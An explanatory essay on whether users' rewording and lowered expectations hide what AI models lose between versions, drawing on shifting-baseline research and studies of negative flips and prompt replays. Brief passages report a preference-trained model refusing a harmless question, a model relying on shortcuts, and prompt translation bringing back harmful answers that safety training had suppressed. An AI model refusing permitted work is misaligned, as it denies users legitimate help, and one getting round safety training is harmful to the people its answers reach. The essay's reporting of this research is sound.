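# Do users' workarounds and changing expectations hide what AI models lose between versions?

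## What is a shifting baseline, and how could it apply to AI models?

A shifting baseline is a change in what people consider normal, which leads them to misjudge how different things are from before. The idea comes from fisheries science, where it helped to explain how scientists could overlook large declines in the fish stocks they studied. AI models change much faster, with developers replacing them every few months. A new model can be better at some things and worse at others, and users adjust their habits to it. If they adjust well enough, an ability could disappear without anyone noticing.

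Boris Cherny, who created and heads Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has described such a habit in himself. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he recalled hunting for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes. He did it the traditional way, taking a snapshot of the memory, opening it in special software and reading through the traces. A newer colleague just told Claude Code that there seemed to be a leak and asked it to find the cause. The tool took the same kind of snapshot, wrote a small program to analyse it, found the fault and submitted a fix faster than Cherny could. In the transcript, Versolexis' *Head of Claude Code*, he admits that he sometimes gets "stuck in an old way of thinking" and reminds himself that "It's not Sonnet 3.5 anymore", referring to a Claude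 model from 2024.

Cherny's habit of reading traces by hand hid an improvement in the model. It would also have hidden a decline, because he couldn't have noticed if a later model had become worse at finding leaks. This is one anecdote from someone whose company sells the tool, and it doesn't show how common such habits are. Some users drop them quickly. Andrej Karpathy, once head of AI at Tesla, wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 per cent to AI agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

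Identifying what a model has lost requires being clear about what changed. A version is one released state of a model, and an update replaces an old version with a new one. A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The product layer sits between the user and the model and includes default settings, hidden instructions, memory handling and the interface. This layer can greatly affect what the model is able to do. When Cherny was building the first prototype of Claude Code, he gave the model a tool for running commands on his computer and asked what music he was listening to, and the model wrote code to find out. In a chat window without that tool, the same version could only have guessed.

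Behaviour, which is what a model does in response to a particular request, also differs from capability, which is what it can do when asked in a suitable way. For example, a model might get a word problem wrong when the user asks for only the answer, but right when the user also asks for the steps. It has the capability, but the first prompt doesn't bring it out. If an update breaks the short prompt and the longer one still works, the model's behaviour has changed but it still has the capability. A repeatable success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks one, because a different wording might work.

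### Where the idea comes from

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem in 1995, in a one-page essay called *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the smaller stocks became the new baseline. For example, if three generations in turn each watch a stock fall by 40 per cent, each will report a loss of 40 per cent, but the stock will have fallen by 78 per cent in total.

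H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, noticed the pattern before Pauly did. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites his 1903 look at how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Their opinions changed remarkably evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones.

Every comparison over time needs a baseline. Alleway and colleagues see a problem when people use their own experience as the baseline, because they then overlook everything that came before it. Fisheries researchers have addressed this by extending the record further into the past. For snapper off eastern Australia, they reconstructed harvests from up to 60 years before the period covered by the existing stock assessment, and the assessment model now starts earlier.

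Papworth, Rist and colleagues set out what a test of shifting baseline syndrome would need in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They distinguish two ways that knowledge of an earlier state can disappear. In generational amnesia, newcomers see the present accurately but never knew the earlier state, and nobody tells them about it. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but forgot it, so they describe the present correctly and believe it was always like that.

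Two other errors are easy to confuse with these. In change blindness, a person keeps an old picture of the world and does not notice that the world has changed. Cherny's leak is an example, because he remembered the old model well but misjudged the current one. A memory illusion is a false recollection, for instance when a community's story about its past replaces a person's memory of what they saw.

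Interviews alone are not enough to tell these apart, so Papworth and colleagues set two conditions. Independent data must show a real change in the system, and the changes people perceive must be checked against those data and found consistent. Many well-known findings lack this check. Saenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), for example, interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California, and the oldest named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. A shifting baseline would produce this difference, but so would exaggeration by the older fishers, and the interviews cannot settle which it was without fish counts from the same places and years.

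### What the bird surveys found

Papworth and colleagues tested their scheme in three case studies. In the two on bushmeat hunters, there was too little wildlife data to draw a conclusion. For the third, they asked 50 people in a Yorkshire village to name the three most common birds at the time of the survey and 20 years earlier, then compared the answers with bird counts. Older and more experienced residents were more accurate about the past, as expected under generational amnesia. Across all ages, 36 per cent of respondents named the same three species for both dates, and they tended to choose birds that were common at the time of the survey, which suggests personal amnesia.

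The survey is limited evidence for a general claim. It covered 50 people in one place, and the bird data went back only a short time, which left little statistical power to separate the effect of age from that of other factors, such as an interest in birdwatching. People who paid no attention to birds 20 years ago, and so had nothing to forget, would also name the same birds twice.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people in southeast England about ten bird species and compared their answers with bird counts for every year since 1966. Each person ranked the birds they recognised by how common they were now, and again by how common they had been when the person was 18. The researchers then measured how closely each ranking matched the counts for the relevant county and year, on a scale from −1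 (exactly the reverse order) to 1 (exactly the same order).

Young and old did about equally well on the present, but agreement on the past rose by 0.007 with every year of age. This puts a person of 65 about 0.28 above a person of 25, even though the older person had to think back much further. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence of generational amnesia. They found little sign of personal amnesia. Of 199 people who had lived in the region at both times and had seen its bird life change, 37 gave the same ranking for both, and only four of those rankings matched the current counts exactly. Older respondents also gave higher conservation priority to two declining species, the house sparrow and the tree pipit, but not to the cuckoo, which is also declining.

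The generational reading has a problem, because everyone answered about their own youth. In 2018, a 25-year-old was recalling 2011 and a 65-year-old was recalling 1971. The younger people did worse on a past they had lived through themselves, which may mean they paid less attention to birds at 18, not that they had never heard about the birds of 1971. The researchers also recruited through conservation charities and ornithological groups, among others, so their respondents probably knew more about birds than most people do.

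The effect seems to fade among people who manage wildlife. In 2021 the same research group published interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds across England. For each of six species, the group asked how many birds lived on the reserve, how many could live there at most, and how many the managers should aim for. People with long experience of a reserve gave much the same figures as people with less. The group calculated that even a far larger sample would have found only differences too small to matter in practice, but this assumes that the small differences found in the 44 interviews are the true ones. The group suggests that the likely reasons are written records, open access to national bird counts, and targets that experienced people and newcomers set together. The one sign of a shifted baseline concerned the nuthatch, which is becoming more common. More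 experienced managers gave it a higher priority, perhaps because they remembered when it was scarcer.

The evidence is mixed, and there is less of it than the idea's fame suggests. By March 2023 other works had cited Pauly's one-page paper 1,560 times, yet Alleway and colleagues still find little empirical work on why baselines shift across whole groups of people and why the shift can go unnoticed. If the reserve managers avoided the shift because they had records, then keeping good records may matter more than having a good memory. Most people who use an AI model are more like the villagers than the managers, because they keep no systematic record of what earlier versions could do for them.

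### Carrying the scheme over to AI models

Put a model in place of the birds and its users in place of the villagers, and there are four possible cases.

| | Users perceive a change | Users perceive no change |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | Correct, provided they have the direction and size right | Missed change: newcomers never knew the old version, long-time users have forgotten it, or they still go by their old picture of it |
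| The model did not change | False alarm: a memory illusion, or a real change somewhere else, for instance in the product layer | Correct |

Users who wrongly report that a model has changed may still have noticed a real change in its answers. For example, a company might keep the same model version but add a hidden instruction to keep answers short, and users might then blame the model for the less detailed answers.

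Some of the changes people miss may be masked losses, which are drops in capability that do not show in results. Users can mask a loss by rewording their requests, by no longer asking, or by expecting less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a week ask for a task. The old version succeeds for 80 of them, and the new version, given the same prompts, succeeds for 60. If the 40 who failed try other wordings and half of them succeed, the total returns to 80. They have found a workaround, a habit of wording or working that people adopt because a model failed at the plain request. If the 40 stop asking instead, the next week brings 60 requests, nearly all of them successful, and the success rate rises. If this continues until hardly anyone asks, the task becomes a disused capability, something a model could once do that people have largely stopped requesting. The 40 may also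 keep asking, get a poorer answer, and rate it as good enough because they now expect no better from such models.

Only users' lowered expectations are a shifting baseline in Pauly's sense. A user who remembers the old version perfectly can still reword a prompt or give up, and the loss won't show in the figures. Fisheries biologists face a similar problem, because a crew can land its usual catch from a smaller stock by staying at sea longer. They therefore divide the catch by the effort that went into it. With AI models, the effort consists of longer prompts and second attempts, which a count of finished tasks leaves out.

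People can also see a decline where there is none. Alleway and colleagues warn that shock at present changes can lead people to imagine a pristine past that never existed. A user who remembers only an old version's best answers can make the same mistake. So can a user whose standards have risen along with the models, and who now sets harder tasks and takes the failures as evidence of decline.

This is an analogy, and surveys about sparrows are not evidence about AI models. Birds declined over decades, while an AI model can be updated within months, which leaves users less time to forget the old version. But new users can join so quickly that a "generation" who never knew the old version may form within a year. Most of the ecological work also concerns decline, whereas AI models have mostly improved, so users' expectations may lag behind the gains, as Cherny's did, even as they overlook particular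 losses.

Papworth's first condition, independent proof of a real change, is in one way easier to meet with software, because anyone who still has access to an old version can run it beside the new one on the same prompts, whereas nobody can go back and recount the birds of 1971. Such comparisons have found real losses. The condition is harder to meet in another way, because a model has more capabilities than anyone could list, and a failed prompt does not prove that one has gone. The second condition requires a record of what users believed about the old and new versions, to compare with those results. Ratings can't provide this, because a steady rating can mean that nothing was lost or that people have come to expect less. If users named the same losses that the side-by-side runs show, and judged them to be about as large, the analogy would fail for those users, and any loss still missing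 from the figures would have to be hidden by what users do rather than by what they have forgotten.

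## How much do models lose when a new version replaces an old one?

Researchers measure losses between versions by giving both versions the same test and comparing the results item by item. An item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 720. The new version could have reached that score by solving 80 items that the old version got wrong and failing 60 that it got right. It would then have lost 8.6 per cent of the items the old version got right, despite its higher score.

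Researchers calculate the rate differently. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced it for image recognition and divided by all test items, which would give 6 per cent here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old version got right. Their rate is closer to what a user would want to know, which is how much of what used to work has stopped working. The rates below follow Sheng and Lu's definition unless otherwise noted, with other researchers' figures converted where necessary.

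When the old version was weak, negative flips are a much larger share of the problems it solved than of all the problems. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of an open model from Meta, on school maths problems. The old version solved 24 per cent of the test and the new one 33 per cent. Negative flips made up 8.5 per cent of all the problems and 35 per cent of those the old version had solved.

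Negative flips occur even when nobody meant to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both labelled 78.3 per cent of the images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If the differences were split evenly, each network failed on about 6.6 per cent of the images that the other got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) also reports negative flips in BERT, an early language model. On one task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8 per cent of all items were negative flips, eight times the gain.

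In the *MUSCLE* experiments, the flip rate tended to be highest where the average score changed least. On a sentence-completion test, Llama 2 scored almost the same as Llama 1 (72.9 against 72.7 per cent) but failed 14 per cent of the items that Llama 1 had got right. Echterhoff and colleagues reduced these losses by about 40 per cent with a small add-on trained to follow the old version wherever the new one was going wrong. They also thought that an update that replaced one wrong answer with another could disrupt users, who may have developed ways of coping with the old mistakes.

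### How many flips happen by chance?

Some negative flips would appear even if a company replaced a model with itself. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama 3.1 twice on 25,282 test items, using the same command. They set the model always to choose its most likely next word, which in theory makes the answers identical, but 1.3 per cent of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 per cent, because tiny rounding errors add up. About half the changes were losses, and the model had originally got only 42 per cent of the items right, so its negative flip rate against itself was roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent.

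Chance plays a much larger part when a model picks its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. Suppose a model answers a question correctly seven times out of ten, and a tester asks the old version and an identical new version once each. If the old version answers correctly, the new one still has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test that helps to decide whether an average has really moved. It ignores the items on which both versions do equally well and compares only the losses with the gains. The statistic is the squared difference between the two, divided by their sum. With 60 losses and 80 gains this is 20² / 140, or about 2.9. If the two versions were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the rise from 700 to 720 could be luck. If the new version had gained 20 items and lost none,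 the average would have risen by the same amount but the statistic would be 20, which is strong evidence of improvement. The more items change in both directions, the harder it is to tell whether the average has improved.

Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided form of the test, which checks only for decline. If a model has not declined, each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the test checks whether losses make up clearly more than half of the changes. They applied it to compressed copies of models, which are cheaper to run than the originals. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it detected a fall in accuracy of just 0.3 percentage points. Two compressed copies of the smaller Llama had nearly the same share of changed items, 8.7 and 9.0 per cent, but only the one with 9.0 per cent had lost accuracy overall.

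McNemar's test is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but less so to a user. The version in the example, with 60 losses and 80 gains, would easily pass a test for decline, but anyone who relied on one of the 60 would still have lost something.

### What repeated testing finds

Testers have to ask each question more than once to tell real changes in single items from luck. In *Beyond the Mean*, independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 questions to each model version ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and were split equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's open models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 with each other. The average score rose from 37.0 to 38.6 per cent for Llama and from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent for Qwen.

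He then borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the error of the questionnaire. For each question, the index is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

where p is the share of the ten answers that were correct and S_diff is the expected error of the difference. To get S_diff, he first worked out an error for each version:

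SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is how widely p varies across the questions, and r measures how well the two halves of the ten answers agree. S_diff is √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²). An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For Llama, S_diff was 0.085, so p had to change by more than 0.167 for a question to count as reliably changed, which meant at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

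More than half the questions could not show any change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Scores on the rest moved a great deal in both directions.

| Update | Questions left | Improved | Deteriorated | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 952 | 321 (34%) | 270 (28%) | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 652 | 306 (47%) | 254 (39%) | 52 |

The losses also differed by subject. Llama got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, while Qwen got worse in law. Each improved in the other three subjects. A physics student who switched to Llama 3.1 because of its higher average would have been slightly worse off on these questions.

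The paper's figures for Llama are inconsistent. Cacioli reports that 21.3 per cent of all 2,000 questions, or 426, changed reliably, but the counts in the table, which cover only part of that set, add up to 591. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which total is right, Llama's performance deteriorated on between 10 and 14 per cent of all the questions.

Some of those questions probably didn't change. A threshold of two answers in ten is strict for a question that a model nearly always gets right, but loose for one it gets right half the time. If two identical versions each answer that second kind of question ten times, their scores will differ by two or more in about half of all trials. Cacioli argues that the index is cautious, because he found even more change when he calculated the error separately for easy and hard questions. The size of the changes is better evidence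 of real change. Among the questions that changed reliably, the typical shift was 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from nine or ten correct answers on a question to one or none.

He also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many improvements and deteriorations would appear by chance. Shuffling could produce as many as 299 deteriorations for Qwen, so its 254 could be due to chance. Llama's 270 exceeded its threshold of 229.

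However, the thresholds suggest that the check doesn't test for noise. If the shuffling swaps all ten old answers to a question with all ten new ones, the size of the change stays the same and only its direction becomes random, like tossing a coin for each changed question. Qwen had 560 changed questions, and 560 tosses give 299 heads or fewer about 95 per cent of the time, which matches the published threshold. Llama's threshold of 229 fits 426 tosses, although the counts he compared with it add up to 591. For 591 tosses the threshold would be about 315, and Llama's deteriorations would fail the check as well. If this reading is right, the check only shows whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, and is little help in telling whether the losses are real.

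Part of the pattern is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Llama 3 got 187 of the remaining questions right at least eight times out of ten. Of these, 105 deteriorated under Llama 3.1 and none improved. Of the 454 questions Llama 3 got right at most twice, 163 improved and none deteriorated. A question near the top has almost no room to rise, and some questions scored that high only because the old version was lucky. Similarly, when a teacher retests the pupils who came top in an exam, their average falls although they know as much as before. This also affects the negative flip rate, because it starts from the questions the old version got right.

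Cacioli replies that regression to the mean should affect all subjects alike, so it can't explain why Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law. This is a fair point, but it is weaker if the old versions scored differently across subjects, because a subject with more high-scoring questions has more room to fall.

Most published results rest on a single answer per question. Cacioli compared single answers from Llama with the index. The single answers missed 179 (42 per cent) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. Of the 329 questions they flagged as changed, 83 had not changed reliably. Those 83 are 25 per cent of the flagged questions, although the paper's summary describes them as 25 per cent of the unchanged ones. They are about 5 per cent of the questions that the index classed as unchanged. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be reliable enough for most comparisons.

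### How the losses vary between tasks

Sheng and Lu covered more models and more kinds of task, but with only one answer per item. They studied six updates of open models and analysed one, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new version was so much stronger. The table gives the negative flip rates for the other five as percentages. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP involve writing short programs.

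| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

The average score rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama, whose MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.6 points. Cacioli found a 1.6-point rise for the same update using his own selection of MMLU-Pro questions, so even the direction of a small change can depend on which questions a tester picks and how they ask them.

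The highest rates probably exaggerate what users lost. GPQA has four options per question, and these models scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so many of the answers they "lost" must have been lucky guesses. Mistral's 55 per cent on MATH is a share of only 449 problems, out of 5,000, that the old version had solved. The rates are lower where the old version was already good. Qwen 3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 school maths problems in GSM8K that Qwen 2.5 had solved. Rerunning the same model might produce about as many failures, judging by the figures from Kübler and colleagues, although they used a different model and different tests.

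Users could prepare for an update if they knew which items were likely to fail, so Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs. One candidate was the new version's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. Others measured how far the new version had moved from the old one, for example by comparing the probability each version assigns to the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each candidate by how often it ranked a lost item above a kept one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

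No sign worked well on every benchmark. The new version's confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, but scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH. Comparisons between the two versions added the most on MATH and programming, though not for every update. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, so a model's uncertainty about that choice captures most of the risk. They suggest that a program depends on every line, so a model can write a fluent program with high confidence and still get one line wrong. Their programming results rest on few cases, with only 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval.

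On MMLU-Pro, the items lost in an update were mostly those the old version had answered with the least confidence. But on HumanEval, the old version's confidence predicted the losses little better than chance. A user who had found the old version reliable at a programming task couldn't assume that the new one would be too.

In practice, users often don't know which of the old version's answers were right, which makes the problem harder. Without that information, the new version's confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old version. In three trials this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, because the old version failed some items that the new one would have got right.

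### Do larger commercial models lose abilities too?

The models in these two studies are all small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers like them because anyone can download the old version and keep running it. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and a model that gets nearly everything right on a test has fewer borderline answers that an update could turn wrong.

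Most of the evidence from commercial models comes from their cheaper tiers. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested models on grading from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, a job that search companies increasingly give them. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the version. When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56 to 36 per cent on one set of passages and from 60 to 39 per cent on another.

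They report that the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0 per cent of the older version's correct grades, but the figure makes sense only as a share of all passages. GPT-4o Mini had been right on about 58 per cent of the passages. Losing 28 per cent of those would lower agreement by at most about 16 percentage points, but it fell by about 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong about half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

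Models lost less in smaller updates. By the same conversion, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 5 per cent of what 3.7 Flash had got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lost about 11 per cent compared with 3.1 Flash Lite, although its overall agreement with the graders rose. Yu and colleagues ran some of the Gemini tests three times and got nearly identical averages, but individual answers can change from right to wrong and from wrong to right without moving the average, so chance may account for part of these smaller losses.

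Some newer, more powerful models have scored lower than their predecessors. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compares successive versions on difficult science problems. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini Pro improved with each version tested, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7 and relied more often on shortcuts in place of proper reasoning. *AutoLab* (2026) covers 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three of the four model families improved with their new version, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than 3.5 Plus. Qwen 3.6 Plus still did well at developing models, but it scored at or near zero on writing code for graphics chips, solving puzzles and speeding up computer systems. MiMo improved overall but also scored lower on graphics-chip code.

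These are average scores, like those in the 2023 study that reported a sharp fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. When an average falls, the share of questions that went from right to wrong must be at least as large as the fall, because any gains offset some of the losses. A rise in the average doesn't show whether the new version lost any correct answers.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) applies repeated testing to OpenAI's larger commercial models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 900 questions on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad maths and following instructions, and each version answers every question 50 times. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the typical error in its measured success rate is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 16 if it answered only ten times. All the responses are public, so even after OpenAI has withdrawn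 the models, researchers can score the responses again to check for losses that nobody thought to look for at the time, including in abilities that people had stopped using.

### Is a lost ability gone, or only harder to reach?

A negative flip is a change in behaviour, and the new model may still have the capability behind it. In the grading study, Yu and colleagues also tried a second set of instructions, which broke the job into a list of questions about each passage and turned the answers into a grade. With these instructions, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human graders more often than GPT-4o Mini did, by 6 percentage points on one set of passages and by 1 on the other, even though agreement had seemed to collapse after the same update with the first instructions.

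Even with the original prompt, GPT-5 Mini was probably not much worse than the old version at telling good passages from bad ones. On the set where exact agreement fell from 60 to 39 per cent, the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.550 to 0.544. If a grader marks everything one point lower, exact agreement drops sharply but the correlation stays the same. The new version seems to have used the scale differently, and a user could perhaps correct for that with a few examples of what each grade means.

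In other cases, a model works out the right answer but fails to give it. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the reasoning behind thousands of grades that older Gemini Flash versions had got right and newer ones had got wrong. With the question-by-question instructions, it classified 18 per cent of the failures as sound reasoning contradicted by the final grade. Gemini 3.8 Flash was assessing models from its own family, but the researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with its categories.

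The fault may also lie outside the model. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the score fell from 57 to 18 per cent. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same copy on different software, which pointed to a bug in the original software. To a user, the model would have seemed suddenly useless, although it still had most of its abilities.

Training can also make a model withhold answers it could still give. Developers usually finish a model by training it towards answers that people prefer. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how this can make some answers worse. They trained a Mistral model on a large collection of preferences and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers before and after. With one common training method, 32 per cent of the answers got better and 27 per cent got worse. With another, more answers got worse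 than better. In one example, the original model answered a harmless question about the toughest questions in the world, while the trained one avoided it. The trained model could probably still have answered, but had learned to be cautious about questions that looked sensitive.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan tested this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). They proposed that a model first implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) biases it towards the tasks in those examples. The old ability would then still exist, but the usual prompt would trigger a different one. A prompt unlike the fine-tuning examples should therefore bring the old ability back. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, they translated the prompts into other languages. This partly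 restored several abilities that fine-tuning had weakened, including learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues reached a similar view in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). When they trained a model on one task after another, its performance on the earlier task fell in the first steps of the new training. They argue that in such cases the model often keeps its knowledge but loses the link between that knowledge and the task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during the new training prevented much of the decline.

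Both papers study a single model that receives further training, but many updates don't work that way. Qwen 3, for example, has different internal dimensions from Qwen 2.5, according to Sheng and Lu, so it is a new network and can't have forgotten anything Qwen 2.5 learned. If it fails at a task Qwen 2.5 could do, it may have learned the task but need a different prompt, or it may never have learned it, in which case rewording the prompt won't help.

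A negative flip alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and most of the studies above tried only one wording per item. Their rates are therefore best read as the share of old successes that users would lose if they kept making the same requests in the same words. Users who reword their requests may recover some of those successes.

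## Can users' rewording hide a weaker model?

Rewording can hide a loss only if the new prompts recover most of what the old prompts lost. Researchers can measure this with a replay, which runs prompts that people wrote for one version on another. Because the prompts stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the model. Researchers have mostly used replays to study how much of the improvement after an upgrade came from users, but the same calculation works for a downgrade.

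### What replays show about upgrades

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 3,750 participants in total. Each participant was randomly assigned one of OpenAI's image generators without being told which: the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step that rewrote their prompts. In December 2023, participants had to copy a picture as closely as possible. In summer 2025, a second group designed logos, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its labels. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth tripled their $4 fee. The generators had no memory of earlier attempts.

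The researchers scored the copies with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, giving similar pictures similar numbers. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged how close the results came to the target. The logos had no target to match, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, picked the better logo in each of nearly 21 million pairs. The researchers turned the wins and losses into a strength score similar to a chess rating.

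People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks. The researchers split the gain into two parts:

total gain = model effect + prompting effect

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

Q is the quality of the results. People wrote the old prompts for DALL-E 2, and other people wrote the new prompts for DALL-E 3. Replaying the old prompts on the new model gives Q(new model, old prompts), which appears in both effects. The table leaves out the group whose prompts were rewritten. Its two columns use different scales, so only the percentages are comparable.

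| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Gain from running DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) | 0.0125 (could be chance) |

In the copying task, people wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2, and the gap widened over successive attempts. The extra words probably added detail, because nouns and adjectives made up about half the words for both models. People had learned without instruction, in under half an hour, that DALL-E 3 could use more detail. But when the researchers ran the longer prompts on DALL-E 2, the copies were no closer to the target than those from the shorter prompts.

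People also wrote about 25 per cent more for DALL-E 3 when designing logos, but gained little from it. Jahani and colleagues think this is because an exact description matters less when many pictures would do than when only one is right.

The difference may have other causes. In a survey reported in Jahani and colleagues' December 2025 preprint, about 12 per cent of the copying group had used GPT models a lot, compared with about 36 per cent of the logo group a year and a half later. The people who got DALL-E 2 in 2025 may therefore have brought good prompting habits from newer models, which would shrink the prompting effect. The logo scores are also less certain. People judged about 19,000 pairs, but they disagreed too much for their ratings to serve as a check on the AI's. The "about half" for copying is also rough, because the evidence for the prompting effect was only moderate (p = 0.024).

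In the copying task, GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts reduced the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58 per cent. GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't fit the target picture. The rewriting made no clear difference for logos. Because it is part of the product layer, it made the copies worse without any change to the image generator. A company could try to make up for a weaker model by rewriting prompts, but it would have to guess what each user wanted.

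### When a workaround is no longer needed

Users outside the laboratory also change their wording when a model changes. Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, studied 500 regular users of Midjourney, an image generator that people used through a public chat channel. After version 4 came out in November 2022, the average prompt grew from about 20 words to 23. One of the three extra words was a filler such as "a" or "the", because users had begun writing in ordinary sentences, which version 4 understood better. They also used more words for colours and camera settings.

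Meanwhile, "realistic", "detailed" and the names of rendering software became less common. Lin attributes this to version 4 making its pictures realistic and detailed by default. A user of version 3 might have typed "cat, super-realistic" as a workaround to get the kind of picture that version 4 produced for "cat". Lin describes the model and the user's words as substitutes in such cases, because improving the model makes the words unnecessary.

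If a later version went back to making less realistic pictures, a user who remembered the old wording could add "realistic" again. The pictures would look as good as before, which would hide the loss. Someone who had joined after version 4 might not know which word to add.

Lin also replayed the final prompts from 1,000 sessions with each version. A language model described every picture, and Lin turned the descriptions into lists of numbers to measure how far changing the prompts, the model or both moved the results from the old pictures towards the new ones. Changing only the prompts accounted for 73 per cent of the shift, and changing only the model accounted for 20 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent appeared only when both changed. One sentence in the paper's introduction attributes the 73 per cent to the model, but the abstract and results section attribute it to the prompts.

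These percentages aren't comparable with those from the DALL-E experiments because they measure how much the content of the pictures changed, which isn't necessarily an improvement. Lin also had to compare prompts from different sessions, so he paired each version 3 prompt with a similar one written for version 4. If one asked for a robot in a forest and the other for a robot in a city, the difference would count as a prompting effect. Pairing version 3 prompts with each other would have attributed nearly all of the change to the prompts, even though nobody had adapted to a new model. So the 73 per cent probably includes a good deal of ordinary variation in what people wanted to draw.

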